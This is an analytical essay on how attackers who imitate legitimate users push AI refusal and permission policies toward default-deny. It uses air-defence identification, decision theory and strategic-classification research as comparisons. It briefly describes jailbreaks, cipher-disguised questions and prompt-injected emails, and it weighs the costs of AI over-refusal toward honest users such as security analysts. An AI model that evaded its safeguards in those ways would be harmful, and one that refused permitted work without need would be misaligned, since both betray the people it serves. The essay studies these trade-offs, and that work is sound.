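# How adversarial exploitation pushes deployed AI toward default-deny policies

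## Defaults, exceptions and the two ways to be wrong

Anyone who has to separate the dangerous from the harmless needs a rule, set in advance, for cases that nobody can settle in time. There are two kinds of rule, known in computer security as default-deny and default-allow. A default-deny rule blocks a request, or treats a party as hostile, unless something shows it to be acceptable. A default-allow rule permits the request, or leaves the party alone, unless something shows it to be dangerous. AI developers set both kinds of rule, for what their models will answer and for what AI agents may do, while attackers probe for gaps. One explanation for why these rules become stricter is that attackers learn to appear harmless, until the people in charge stop trusting the signs of harmlessness. Air defence has faced the same problem since at least the Second World War and has a long record of mistakes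 to learn from.

Suppose an air-defence battery detects an aircraft heading towards it and sends out a coded challenge. Friendly aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer such challenges automatically, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). If no answer comes, the aircraft may be an enemy bomber, but it may also be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or last week's code, or a civilian aircraft that never carried military codes. The crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire.

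Suppose a user pastes several hundred lines of malware, code written to damage or take over computers, into a chat with a language model and asks what it does. The user may work for a hospital whose machines the malware has just infected, may be studying for a security exam, or may want to adapt the malware and use it on somebody. All three would type much the same question. The model has only the conversation, including anything the user adds, such as a remark about being a security analyst, and perhaps the history of the account.

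The transponder reply and the stated profession are both signs, meaning that whoever gives one is treated more leniently. The rule that grants this treatment is an exception. A battery with orders to fire on everything else spares the aircraft that answers correctly, and a model that refuses questions about malware may still answer people who defend networks. Imitation is when an adversary shows a sign it has no right to use. The stated profession is much easier to copy, because anybody can type a job title. A secure transponder reply depends on a secret code, though IFF has limits of its own.

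Each decision can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm treats a harmless party or request as hostile, as when the battery shoots down the friendly aircraft or the model turns the hospital's analyst away. Soldiers call it fratricide when they attack their own or allied forces by mistake, and AI researchers call it over-refusal when a system refuses a request it should have answered. A miss treats a hostile party or request as harmless, so the bomber gets through or the criminal gets a useful explanation. Changing the default only reduces one error by increasing the other. Without new information, a crew that wants fewer misses has to fire on more of the aircraft it is unsure about, and some of those will be friendly. Better information can reduce both errors at once, which is why the reliability of signs matters so much.

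### Three orders for an unidentified aircraft

American commanders set the default by order. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) lists three "weapons control statuses", with definitions from doctrine shared by all the US services. A commander declares one of them for a particular area and time, within the rules of engagement, the directives that govern when forces may fight.

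| Order | Whom a unit may fire on | What happens to an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | "any target not positively identified as friendly" | The unit may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only targets that count as hostile under the rules of engagement | The unit leaves it alone |
| Weapons hold | Nobody, except in self-defence or on orders from higher authority | The unit leaves it alone unless one of those conditions applies |

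Under both weapons free and weapons tight, a known friend is safe and a known enemy is a target. The two orders differ only in how they treat unidentified aircraft, with weapons free being default-deny and weapons tight default-allow. Under weapons hold, higher command decides whether to fire, except when the unit is defending itself.

The Army calls weapons tight, a default-allow order, "the normal status" in air defence, but the order doesn't define what counts as hostile. Commanders decide that using separate criteria, and one of the Army's examples is an aircraft "not providing an appropriate friendly identification code". Where that criterion applies, a commander may declare a silent aircraft hostile, and a battery under weapons tight may then fire on it. This helps explain how the "normal" order can coexist with a much harsher description of practice that the U.S. Naval Institute published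 in May 1989, ten months after an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to that article, the burden of proof had rested with the aircraft for years, and crews would almost certainly judge an aircraft hostile and engage it if it failed to prove itself friendly.

An AI policy can have the same gap. A developer may tell a model to refuse only harmful requests, which sounds like default-allow. But if the system that classifies requests labels every question about malware harmful, the hospital's analyst still faces a default-deny rule. How a policy treats unproved cases is a better guide to its default than its name.

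A default can also apply to only some types of aircraft. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, allows a brigade to set one status for drones and another for helicopters and aeroplanes. The Army warns that many friendly drones carry no IFF equipment and are similar or identical to the enemy's, so the lack of an IFF reply is weak evidence that a drone is hostile. Under weapons free, such a drone has no way to identify itself as friendly. The Army's remedy is to plan procedures for these drones in advance. Procedural identification, as the field manual describes it, separates users of the airspace by place, height, heading and time, so an aircraft's presence where a friendly one is expected is itself evidence that it is friendly. The Army revised both manuals in 2025, releasing the new drone manual in May, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP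 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025); the definitions above come from the previous editions.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

A harmful default is a standing rule that injures or refuses innocent people who cannot prove their status. The term covers both shooting anyone who has not proved they are a friend and refusing anyone who has not proved a legitimate purpose, though the first is far more serious.

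Air defence and deployed AI involve the same kind of decision. Someone must act without knowing who is on the other side. Each possible error does harm, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Some parties carry a sign that should help identify them, but an adversary who works out how the sign changes the decision has a reason to copy it. Findings from air defence about how such signs become unreliable may therefore apply to AI.

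Findings about how strict to make a rule carry over to chatbots much less well. A false alarm in air defence can kill people, whereas one in a chatbot usually denies someone help that they might find elsewhere. The loss can still be serious if that person is defending a network during an attack. Many moral philosophers also hold that injuring someone is worse than failing to help them, even when the outcomes are equally bad, and a refusal is normally a failure to help.

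The cases also differ in how much time there is to decide. According to the U.S. Army, crews of some short-range weapons have so little time to stop a small drone or a rocket that they cannot wait for permission to pass through the chain of command. Commanders can delegate the authority to fire, but the Army's drone manual tells them to weigh the quicker response against the risk of destroying friendly drones. *Counterair Operations*, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for fighting enemy aircraft and missiles, calls for sorting friend from foe as early as possible, then immediately calls for "great caution" with autonomous identification because of the danger of friendly fire. A chatbot also answers within seconds, but its developer rarely has to settle the matter that quickly. The company can ask a user for evidence, spend days checking it, and revise the rule the next month.

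The two cases also differ in how reversible a mistake is. An American commander who discovers a mistake can order "hold fire", which requires crews to stop even missiles already in flight if technically possible, but there is no remedy after a missile hits. A refused user can rephrase, appeal or try a different model. So can an attacker, who can also try thousands of wordings with little effort. No bomber crew can do that, so the AI developer has a reason for strictness that the battery commander lacks.

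Errors can also be harder to notice in AI than in air defence. Shooting down an airliner leads to an investigation, but a wrongly refused user may just close the window, and a developer may never learn that its model's answer helped a criminal months later. Estimates of both kinds of error are therefore likely to be less reliable for AI, at least compared with shootings serious enough to be investigated.

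### The AI rules and the attacks on them

A refusal policy determines what a model will and will not answer. A permission policy determines what an AI agent may do. An agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, running programs or spending money. If its permission policy requires it to ask a person before each important step, the policy resembles weapons hold.

Developers often enforce these policies with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. They can also set it to block some requests that are probably harmless, which is known as a safety margin. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will carry them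 out.

Only some of these attacks involve imitation. A user who poses as a hospital analyst imitates a legitimate user, and an injected email can imitate the owner's instructions. A user who translates a forbidden question into a cipher hides it from the classifier without imitating anyone. Both kinds of attack produce misses and can push a developer towards stricter rules. But the cipher gives nobody a reason to distrust hospital analysts, so an argument about the collapse of exceptions needs evidence of attacks that involve imitation.

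### The claim in five steps

The claim that exploitation pushes AI systems towards default-deny is a chain, and it can break at any link:

1. An exception exists. Some rule spares people or requests that carry a certain sign.
2. Adversaries imitate the sign. They have to do so in fact; the mere possibility is not enough.
3. The sign loses value. Impostors become common enough among its bearers that the sign no longer separates the harmless from the dangerous.
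4. Designers widen the default. They narrow or drop the exception, or extend the harsh treatment to cases that it used to leave alone, and they do it because of the imitation.
5. Innocent parties pay. People with a true claim to the exception lose their protection or their access.

If 99 of every 100 people who say they are security analysts are telling the truth, the claim is still informative after one impostor is caught. It becomes a poor guide when impostors make up a large share of the people who make it. How large a share a designer should tolerate depends on the relative harm of helping an impostor and refusing an honest user.

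The move from a devalued sign to a wider default is the most doubtful part of the chain, because designers have other choices. They can replace the sign with one that is harder to copy, as in verified access, where a user's identity and employer are checked before the safeguards are loosened. They can also look for further evidence, or keep the exception and accept more misses. Even a clear record of imitation followed by a stricter rule therefore doesn't establish that the imitation forced the change.

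Four other causes can produce the same result. Equipment failure is the simplest: a transponder breaks, or a classifier misreads an innocent question, and someone suffers under a rule that nobody has changed. This error would happen even if no adversary used tricks. More dangerous capabilities increase the harm done by wrongly granting a request. Once a model can write working attack software, its developer has reason to refuse more requests even if liars are no more common than before. If fear of blame is the cause, rules should tighten after an embarrassing story in the press, whether or not anyone has measured a rise in imitation. Changes caused by government pressure should follow an official demand. These causes can mix, since a government may make its demand because of exploitation that it has seen or fears.

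Attacks can also lead defenders to harm innocent people when the attackers haven't imitated them. In July 1943, off Sicily, American gunners destroyed 23 of 144 American transport aircraft that were carrying paratroopers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the aircraft flew the agreed route and showed the agreed amber lights, but some units had never received word of them, and German bombers had raided the same beachhead earlier that night. The article attributes the shooting to stress and expectation. The gunners had already learned to fire on sight from two days of ordinary air attacks, without the Germans having to copy the amber lights.

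A stricter default can easily be mistaken for a response to imitators when the stated reason is growing danger, as a recent change in policy over American military bases shows. In December 2025 the US Secretary of War signed new guidance that gave commanders of these bases, which operate under different rules from a war zone, wider discretion against drones. The guidance classes all unauthorised drone flights as surveillance threats, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Pentagon Updates Installation’s Drone Procedure* (2026). Authorised flights are excepted, but an innocent hobbyist who strays too close now falls into the same class as a spy. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on the guidance, explains the change by saying that about ten older memoranda were inadequate for the current drone threat. That reason does not depend on anyone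 having faked an authorisation.

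## How error costs and imitation set the best default

Growing danger and imitation can both make a rule stricter, and a short calculation from decision theory separates their effects. It uses the share of parties that are hostile, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the strength of the sign. More dangerous capabilities make a miss worse, while imitation weakens the sign. Whether either change should alter the default depends on the other quantities, and for many plausible values imitation makes no difference.

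### The rule for an opponent who does not adapt

Let *p* be the probability that a party is hostile. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, each compared with deciding that case correctly. Allowing the party is a mistake only if it is hostile, so the expected cost of allowing is *p* × *M*. Denying is a mistake only if the party is harmless, so the expected cost of denying is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Denying is cheaper when

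*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds that the party is hostile. The designer should deny when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applied this threshold to spam filters, where blocking a legitimate email is worse than missing spam. In its experiments, a correct decision earned one point, a missed spam email lost one, and blocking a legitimate email lost 10, 100 or 1,000. Even with the 10-point penalty, a false alarm scores 11 points less than a correct decision, while a miss scores only 2 less. The filter should therefore block an email only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. This is a default-allow rule, because an email that is equally likely to be spam or legitimate goes through.

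Now suppose that a miss is 2,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. This figure is only an illustration, but it might apply if a wrong answer could help somebody shut down a hospital, while a wrong refusal wastes a few minutes of an honest user's time. The designer should then deny whenever the odds of hostility exceed 1 to 2,000, or when *p* is above about 0.05%. Even without any imitation, this rule denies a user who is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

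### How a sign changes the odds

The strength of a sign of hostility is its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which attackers show the sign divided by the rate at which honest parties show it. Multiplying the original odds that a party is hostile by this ratio gives the odds after the party shows the sign.

Suppose that half of honest users state a relevant profession and that only 1% of attackers do so, because most have not yet thought of it. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.5, or 1/50, so stating a profession lowers the odds that a user is hostile by a factor of fifty. Attackers stay silent 99% of the time and honest users 50% of the time, so silence nearly doubles those odds. Stating a profession is therefore much stronger evidence of honesty than silence is of hostility.

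Signal detection theory describes the same problem when the evidence comes in degrees. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people scowl harder on average, but some people scowl when they are concentrating, so the two ranges overlap. The observer must choose a point on the scale, called the criterion, and treat every scowl beyond it as anger. Moving the criterion doesn't change sensitivity, which is how far apart the two ranges are. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, make the same distinction in medicine and industry between methods that make a diagnosis more accurate and methods that choose a better threshold for acting on it.

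The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is the z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. If the designer flags users who do not state a profession, and this catches 99% of attackers but also flags 50% of honest users, *d′* is about 2.3. Once attackers state a profession as often as honest users do, the system flags half of each group and *d′* falls to zero. A stricter default cannot restore the information lost through imitation, because it changes only the criterion and not the sensitivity.

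### When imitation flips the policy

In the table's example, 1,000 of 100,000 users are attackers, and costs are measured in units of one false alarm. "After imitation" means that attackers show the sign as often as honest users do.

| Group | Honest users | Attackers | Cost of allowing the group | Cost of denying the group | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign, before imitation | 49,500 | 10 | 20,000 | 49,500 | Allow |
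| Without the sign, before imitation | 49,500 | 990 | 1,980,000 | 49,500 | Deny |
| With the sign, after imitation | 49,500 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 49,500 | Deny |
| Without the sign, after imitation | 49,500 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 49,500 | Deny |

Before imitation, the best policy is default-deny with an exception for people who show the sign. After imitation, it is default-deny for everyone, as the claimed mechanism predicts, and the number of honest users turned away doubles from 49,500 to 99,000.

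Very few impostors are needed to make refusal the better choice. Once 25 attackers show the sign, allowing everyone who shows it costs 50,000 in misses, while refusing them all costs 49,500 in false alarms. More than 99.9% of the people showing the sign are still honest, and it still lowers the odds of hostility about twentyfold, but that evidence is no longer strong enough to justify allowing them all. If one in a hundred people presenting as security analysts is an impostor, the designer should refuse the whole group whenever a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm.

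The result also depends heavily on the share of users who are attackers. Before imitation, the designer should allow people with the sign as long as the original odds that a user is an attacker, divided by 50, stay below 1 to 2,000, which holds until attackers make up about 2.4% of all users. After imitation, the sign no longer lowers the odds, and the limit drops to about 0.05%. Imitation therefore changes the best policy for people with the sign from "allow" to "deny" only if the share of attackers is between those two figures. Above 2.4%, the designer should have been refusing these people even before imitation, and below 0.05%, the designer should keep allowing them however freely attackers copy the sign.

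Just below the band, when attackers make up between about 0.025% and 0.05% of users, imitation makes the best policy more lenient. Before imitation, the designer should refuse people without the sign once attackers exceed about 0.025% of users, because lacking the sign nearly doubles the odds that a user is an attacker. After imitation, the designer can learn nothing from a missing sign, and the limit for these people rises to 0.05%. Below 0.025%, the best policy admits everyone both before and after imitation.

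The odds at the top of the band are fifty times the odds at the bottom because the sign was originally fifty times more common among honest users than among attackers. If it had been only ten times more common, the band would have run from 0.05% to about 0.5%. So anyone who says that imitation forced a designer to change the default needs a rough idea of how common attackers were, how reliable the sign used to be, and how the designer weighed the two errors.

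Suppose next that every attacker adopts the sign. It is now twice as common among attackers as among honest users and has become evidence of hostility. At 1,000 attackers in 100,000, the designer should refuse people who show it and allow people who don't, since no attackers remain among the silent. Attackers would notice and fall silent. They have no reason to move again once the designer refuses both groups, which in this example is the best policy as long as anywhere from about 2.5% to 97.5% of attackers show the sign. (Experiments on language models have found that stating an authorisation can raise refusals, though an abundance of impostors is only one possible reason.)

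That resting point is unstable. If showing the sign takes attackers even a little effort, they will stop once it no longer helps them. The sign then becomes informative again, so the designer has reason to restore the exception, which gives attackers a reason to start showing the sign again.

### Filters and spammers

Dalvi and colleagues found a cycle of this kind in a simulation with real emails. They began with naive Bayes, a common filter that learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and combines the words as if they were independent. The emails, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam, came from a linguistics mailing list. Without an adversary, the filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked two legitimate ones.

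The simulated spammers then disguised their messages by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Each added word reduced their gain by one unit and getting a message through was worth 20, so they added at most 20 words and gave up on any message that needed more. The filter now missed all 481 spam messages.

Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that accounts for the disguise, rather than making the old one stricter across the board. For each email, it works out which pieces of spam a spammer would have turned into that email with the least effort, and adds up their probabilities. An email with just enough linguistics vocabulary to pass the old filter now looks suspicious. A clumsy but legitimate email that the old filter had blocked looks less suspicious than before, because a spammer would have disguised it. The new filter missed 93 pieces of spam and blocked no legitimate mail, slightly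 better on both errors than the original filter had done before spammers started disguising their mail.

This is the best evidence in the formal literature against the idea that imitation must lead to a harsher default. But the improvement came from traces left by the imitation. When spammers replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words, the new filter recovered less. It missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the old filter, and wrongly blocked one legitimate message. A single sign that is either present or absent, like a typed job title, leaves no such trace unless the designer can also check something else, such as the account's history.

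The filter's designer also knew the spammers' costs and strategy, while the spammers assumed that the filter made no allowance for their attack. The spammers knew exactly how the original filter worked, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They showed that attackers can often succeed without that knowledge. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of a message, they gave efficient methods of learning enough from the outside to build an attack, and demonstrated them on spam data. Not knowing how a filter works may slow attackers down, but a designer should not rely on that for long.

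When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the contest never reached a stable state. Spammers filled their messages with words the filter associated with legitimate mail, so those words stopped being signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped them, and a round later the same words worked as disguise again. The filter's performance swung between two levels. In such a contest, a designer who permanently abandons a sign loses any value it regains after attackers move on, but one who restores it has to expect attackers to exploit it again.

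### When honest people can respond too

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone change their behaviour, whereas spam research assumes that only the attackers do. One player, called Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may spend resources to change how he looks before Jury decides. Jury wants to classify people according to what they were before the change. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule first, knowing that the other will make the best reply.

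Their example is school admissions. Studies have linked the number of books in a home to success at school, so an admissions office might want to count books, but parents can buy more to get their children in. Suppose, for illustration, that the office wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, and that a place is worth the price of 100 books to any family. If the office sets the bar at 50, a family with no books will buy 50 and get in. If it sets the bar at 150, only families that start with more than 50 books can reach it for less than the place is worth, so the office admits exactly the children it wanted.

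Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule of this form, a single threshold raised to allow for gaming, is the best available when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change depends on what the new state costs minus what the person already has. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable.

Here the designer can respond to gaming by raising the bar and still keep the exception, because books cost money and families that already own more need to buy fewer. But anyone can type "I am a security analyst" without effort. Under the same model, if all changes are effortless, everyone will adopt any profile the rule accepts, so Jury can only accept everyone or reject everyone. Strategic classification thus separately leads to the same result as the worked example. When anyone can copy a sign without effort and the designer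 has no other information, the designer can only choose which default to apply to everyone.

Few attackers, however, can disguise everything without losing something they need. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes a malware link from a message has defeated the purpose of sending it. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of what a spammer would lose by changing each feature. It beat a standard classifier even when those estimates were wrong and when there was little gaming. A language model can similarly give less weight to who the user claims to be and more to what the user asks for, since someone who needs working attack code must eventually ask for it. This helps less where defenders need the same thing.

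The result about a single bar rests on strong assumptions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs implausibly require that, for any two profiles, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) says work in the field typically assumes that everyone wants acceptance and faces the same costs, and that the designer knows those costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops much of this. Its designer knows neither people's true features nor their costs, which may differ from person to person, and has to learn by trying successive rules and watching how people respond. This is closer to the position of an AI developer, who cannot easily tell how much effort a criminal or a student will put into a question. The models with stronger assumptions are a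 better guide to which direction gaming should move a rule than to how far.

### What the higher bar costs honest people

In the admissions example, the office makes no mistakes, but a family with 60 books has to buy 90 more that nobody will read. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) focuses on this loss and defines a rule's "social burden" as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance must incur to get it.

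They assume that looking worse takes no effort or money and that looking better takes more the further one goes. Any rule then amounts to a bar, the minimum estimated probability of being deserving that a person needs to be accepted. If nobody games the rule and both errors count equally, the best bar is 50%. If people do game it, the institution's accuracy peaks at some bar at or above 50% and falls on either side, while the burden on deserving people never falls as the bar rises. So whenever the institution gains accuracy by raising the bar from 50%, that burden grows. The fully strategic solution, which Hardt and colleagues set out to find, gives the institution its greatest accuracy but also imposes the greatest burden of any sensible bar.

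The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the bar widens the gap in burden between two groups if deserving members of one tend to score lower, given a mild condition on costs. The gap can also widen when both groups have the same scores but the same improvement costs one group more. They illustrate the first case with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a lender that raises its bar to counter gaming burdens the Black borrowers more. Milli and colleagues assumed a simple cost for each extra point and did not observe what borrowers spend, so the size of the gap is only illustrative.

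They recommend a bar somewhere between the naive and the fully strategic one, and suggest raising it gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new rule. If a developer's misses are 2,000 times as harmful as its false alarms, the starting bar is far above 50%, and the developer would accept only people who are at least 99.95% likely to be harmless, even before allowing for gaming. Their warning about the burden on honest people still applies, but their model understates it in one respect. It counts the burden of getting accepted, but leaves out the harm to honest users who are refused because they have no way to prove anything.

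### Guards at the hive

Biologists have measured something close to the threshold rule in animals. In 1989 Kern Reeve proposed that an animal telling welcome visitors from unwelcome ones should accept those that differ from a familiar pattern by less than some threshold. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of visitor and how much harm each kind of error does. When intruders are more common, the animal should be stricter, and so should turn away more welcome visitors too.

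Honeybees steal honey from other hives, and guards at the entrance sniff each arriving bee. In *En garde*, Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008) set off robbing by placing a dish of sugar solution at one hive, whose foragers then searched the area, including five other hives a few metres away. Before and after this, they placed a total of 960 bees, one at a time, at the entrances of those five hives. Within 15 minutes, guards' acceptance of their own hive's bees fell from 74% to 52%, and their acceptance of outsiders fell from 59% to 30%. The number of guards rose by only about a fifth, and the first guard to meet a bee accepted or rejected it much as the group did, so most of the change came from individual guards becoming stricter.

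Couvillon and colleagues found no sign that guards treated bees from the robber hive differently from bees of another hive that had not robbed anyone. Robbing also did not make the guards clearly better or worse at telling nestmates from outsiders. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted while their sensitivity stayed roughly the same.

As with the gunners off Sicily, innocent parties suffered because of an attack that involved no imitation. The robbers became more numerous but smelled no more like the residents than before, which raises *p* in the formula and leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. A rise in attacks alone can therefore produce a harsher default.

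Support for Reeve's model extends beyond bees. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited the model and found 45 that directly tested a prediction. About 80% of these agreed with the model, 9% disagreed and the rest agreed in part. These percentages count papers and don't measure the size of the effects, and more than three quarters of the tests concerned the same simple version of the model. One study that didn't fit the model found that paper wasps living with a parasitic species made more errors of both kinds, admitting more intruders and rejecting more of their own. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may be manipulating the wasps' recognition. They want the theory extended to cover manipulation, which would bring it closer to the human cases.

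### Where the case for denial weakens

The formula assumes that a denial stops the attacker, but attackers often have a substitute, such as another model, a search engine, or an accomplice. Denial then prevents only part of the harm, so the cost of a miss should include only that part. The next table recalculates the example for different shares of attackers who would do the same damage even if denied.

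| Attackers with a substitute | Harm that a denial prevents, in false alarms | Share of attackers at which imitation turns "allow" into "deny" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.05% to 2.4% |
| 90% | 200 | 0.5% to 20% |
| 99% | 20 | 4.8% to 71% |

If 1,000 of 100,000 users are attackers and 90% of those attackers have a substitute, the designer should still drop the exception after imitation. If 99% have one, the designer should allow everybody, with or without the sign, even after imitation is complete.

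Honest users may also have substitutes, which reduce the harm of a false alarm. If a refused analyst can recover 90% of the loss by going elsewhere, and 90% of attackers can go elsewhere too, the two effects cancel and the ratio returns to 2,000 to 1. Substitutes favour leniency only if attackers find them more easily than honest users do. That may well be true where the law or an employer forbids the alternative, since honest users are more likely to obey such rules than criminals are. It is less likely where the alternative takes skill or money that the attacker lacks. Denial also keeps some value if the attacker's substitute is slower or worse than the original.

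Persistence helps an attacker much as a substitute does. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Unless the developer also limits attempts or closes accounts, the rule fully blocks an honest user who gives up after one refusal but barely hinders the attacker.

A false alarm may itself cause a security loss, because some of the people refused are defending something. The example counted every refusal as a loss of one unit. If one honest user in a hundred is a defender whose refusal leads to as much damage as a miss, the average loss per false alarm rises from 1 unit to 21. Refusing the 49,500 honest users with the sign then loses 1,039,500 units, while allowing the 500 impostors among them loses 1,000,000. The designer should now keep the exception, even though attackers show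 the sign as often as honest users do. The numbers are invented and the margin is narrow, but the example shows that a small share of defenders can reverse the answer. The designer will reach this answer only by counting the defenders' losses, which are easy to overlook because they happen on somebody else's network.

More generally, the designer who chooses the ratio may not bear the costs. Suppose a developer counts only a tenth of what refusals cost its users, and so uses a ratio of 2,000 instead of the true 200. Once imitation is complete, it will refuse everyone as soon as attackers exceed 0.05% of users, although the true ratio would justify allowing everyone until attackers reached about 0.5%. Between those thresholds, default-deny is the best policy for the developer but not for everyone as a whole. The bias can also make a developer too lenient, because the victims of an attack are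 often not its customers and it may discount their losses. Which bias is stronger probably depends on which kind of error brings a company more press coverage.

A sign that is harder to copy, such as a coded transponder reply, can stay useful if attackers would lose more than they gain by faking it and honest users can still manage to get it. In the running example, with 1,000 attackers among 100,000 users, the exception is worth keeping as long as attackers show the sign less than about a twentieth as often as honest users. If half of honest users carry it, the exception is worth keeping until about 2.5% of attackers have it too. If a burdensome check means that only a tenth of honest users carry it, that limit falls to about 0.5%, and the other nine tenths of honest users are still refused.

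Making everyone work harder for recognition does not reliably improve it. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, model a contest in which a guard and an honest party each choose how much effort to put into recognition, while a mimic chooses how much to put into confusion. When all three make an effort, the guard picks the honest party over the mimic with probability 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the mimic's gain from confusion divided by the honest party's gain from recognition. If the mimic has four times as much to gain, the guard is right one time in five. The guard's own stake does not affect this probability, because the honest party reduces its effort by exactly as much as the guard puts in.

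The model concerns evolution and assumes particular cost curves, and a company has options that a bird or an insect lacks, such as refusing to deal with anyone who won't supply evidence. But the imbalance Sheehan and Reeve describe is familiar. A student with a passing question won't spend a day proving who they are, while a criminal who expects to make money from the answer might. A check that takes equal effort from everyone can therefore favour the wrong applicants. It works better when honest people already have proof, as when an analyst's employer can confirm their job with one email.

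## How friend-or-foe identification was designed around deception

A coded transponder reply is much harder to copy than a typed job title, and engineers have worked for decades to keep it that way. An enemy who can answer a friendly challenge may pass as a friend, and one who can send a convincing challenge may trick friendly aircraft into revealing their positions by answering. *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes the attempts to prevent both. A congressional committee requested it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths.

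### Challenge and reply

American forces then used a system called Mark XII, whose encrypted military format was Mode 4. The report's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* explains how an exchange in Mode 4 works:

1. A radar detects an aircraft. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar's, sends a challenge in that direction at 1,030 megahertz.
2. The challenge opens with four pulses that set the timing. Up to 32 more pulses carry an encrypted message, which shows that the challenge comes from a friendly interrogator.
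3. The aircraft's transponder checks the message and ignores the challenge if it is not valid.
4. If the challenge is valid, the transponder sends three pulses in all directions at 1,090 megahertz. It can start them after any of 16 delays, so the length of the delay carries a little information too.
5. The direction of the radar beam shows which aircraft replied, and the operator sees the result on the radar screen.

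A correct reply is good evidence of a friend as long as enemies cannot produce one. But the equipment has no signal that means "enemy", and friends, allies without the equipment and airliners can also fail to reply.

The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on the mix of friendly and enemy aircraft in the air. Suppose that 90% of friendly aircraft reply correctly and no enemy does. If 500 friendly and 500 enemy aircraft are in the air, 50 friends and all 500 enemies will be silent, so 91% of the silent aircraft are hostile. If 980 of the 1,000 aircraft are friendly, 98 friends and 20 enemies will be silent, so only 17% of the silent aircraft are hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment expected friendly aircraft to greatly outnumber enemy aircraft in most wars American forces fought after the Soviet collapse, and concluded that a missing reply would then probably not justify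 firing.

The Office also found that pilots and ships' crews hesitate to fire on an aircraft only because it doesn't reply. That seems to contradict the U.S. Naval Institute, which wrote that crews would almost certainly engage an aircraft that failed to prove itself friendly. The difference may depend partly on what the crew is defending, which the Office's report discusses in another chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide*. During hostilities, the US Navy treated any aircraft approaching an aircraft carrier as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker that got through might disable the ship and everything on it. Fighters defending a large area of Western Europe would have left an unknown aircraft alone until they had positive evidence that it was hostile, because later layers of defence could still stop it.

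Shooting down a friend is equally bad near a carrier and in area defence. The Navy chose default-deny because failing to stop an enemy would do it much more harm, and the Office's explanation doesn't depend on enemies faking replies. The default also determines which equipment is useful. A pilot returning to a carrier needs a reliable way to prove he is a friend. A fighter pilot on area defence already assumes that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, so he gains little from a friend identifier and needs a way to recognise enemies.

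### What enemies could do, and what the remedies cost

The earliest electronic identification signals had no protection against copying. In 1939 the US Navy mounted rods on a pole above a destroyer and turned them with a motor, so that the ship's radar echo rose and fell in a recognisable pattern. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that an enemy could easily have copied this signal. The first transponders, Mark I and Mark II, answered radar pulses on the radar's own frequency. By 1941 friendly radars used too many frequencies for one transponder to cover, so Mark III moved identification to a separate band. The Office attributes this change to the number of frequencies in use, not to deception.

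A challenge in the later Mark X system consisted of two pulses a few millionths of a second apart. Anyone who sent two pulses with the right gap could make a transponder answer, and the format was public because the military had released it for civilian use by 1953. Work on an encrypted challenge began in 1954 and led to Mode 4. The Office describes this as fixing an obvious weakness and gives no case of an enemy exploiting it. In 1972, however, some American fighters over North Vietnam carried equipment, code-named Combat Tree, that could pick up identification replies from North Vietnamese aircraft. This came too late to explain the 1954 decision, but it shows that the designers had good reason to worry.

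Encryption stops an enemy from composing a valid challenge or reply, but the enemy can still record a real one and resend it, or guess. The Office thought modern electronics could transmit scores of guesses a second. The best protection against replay is to change the code before a recording becomes useful. Units using Mark XII changed codes with printed keys, which they had to receive, guard and set mechanically in each transponder.

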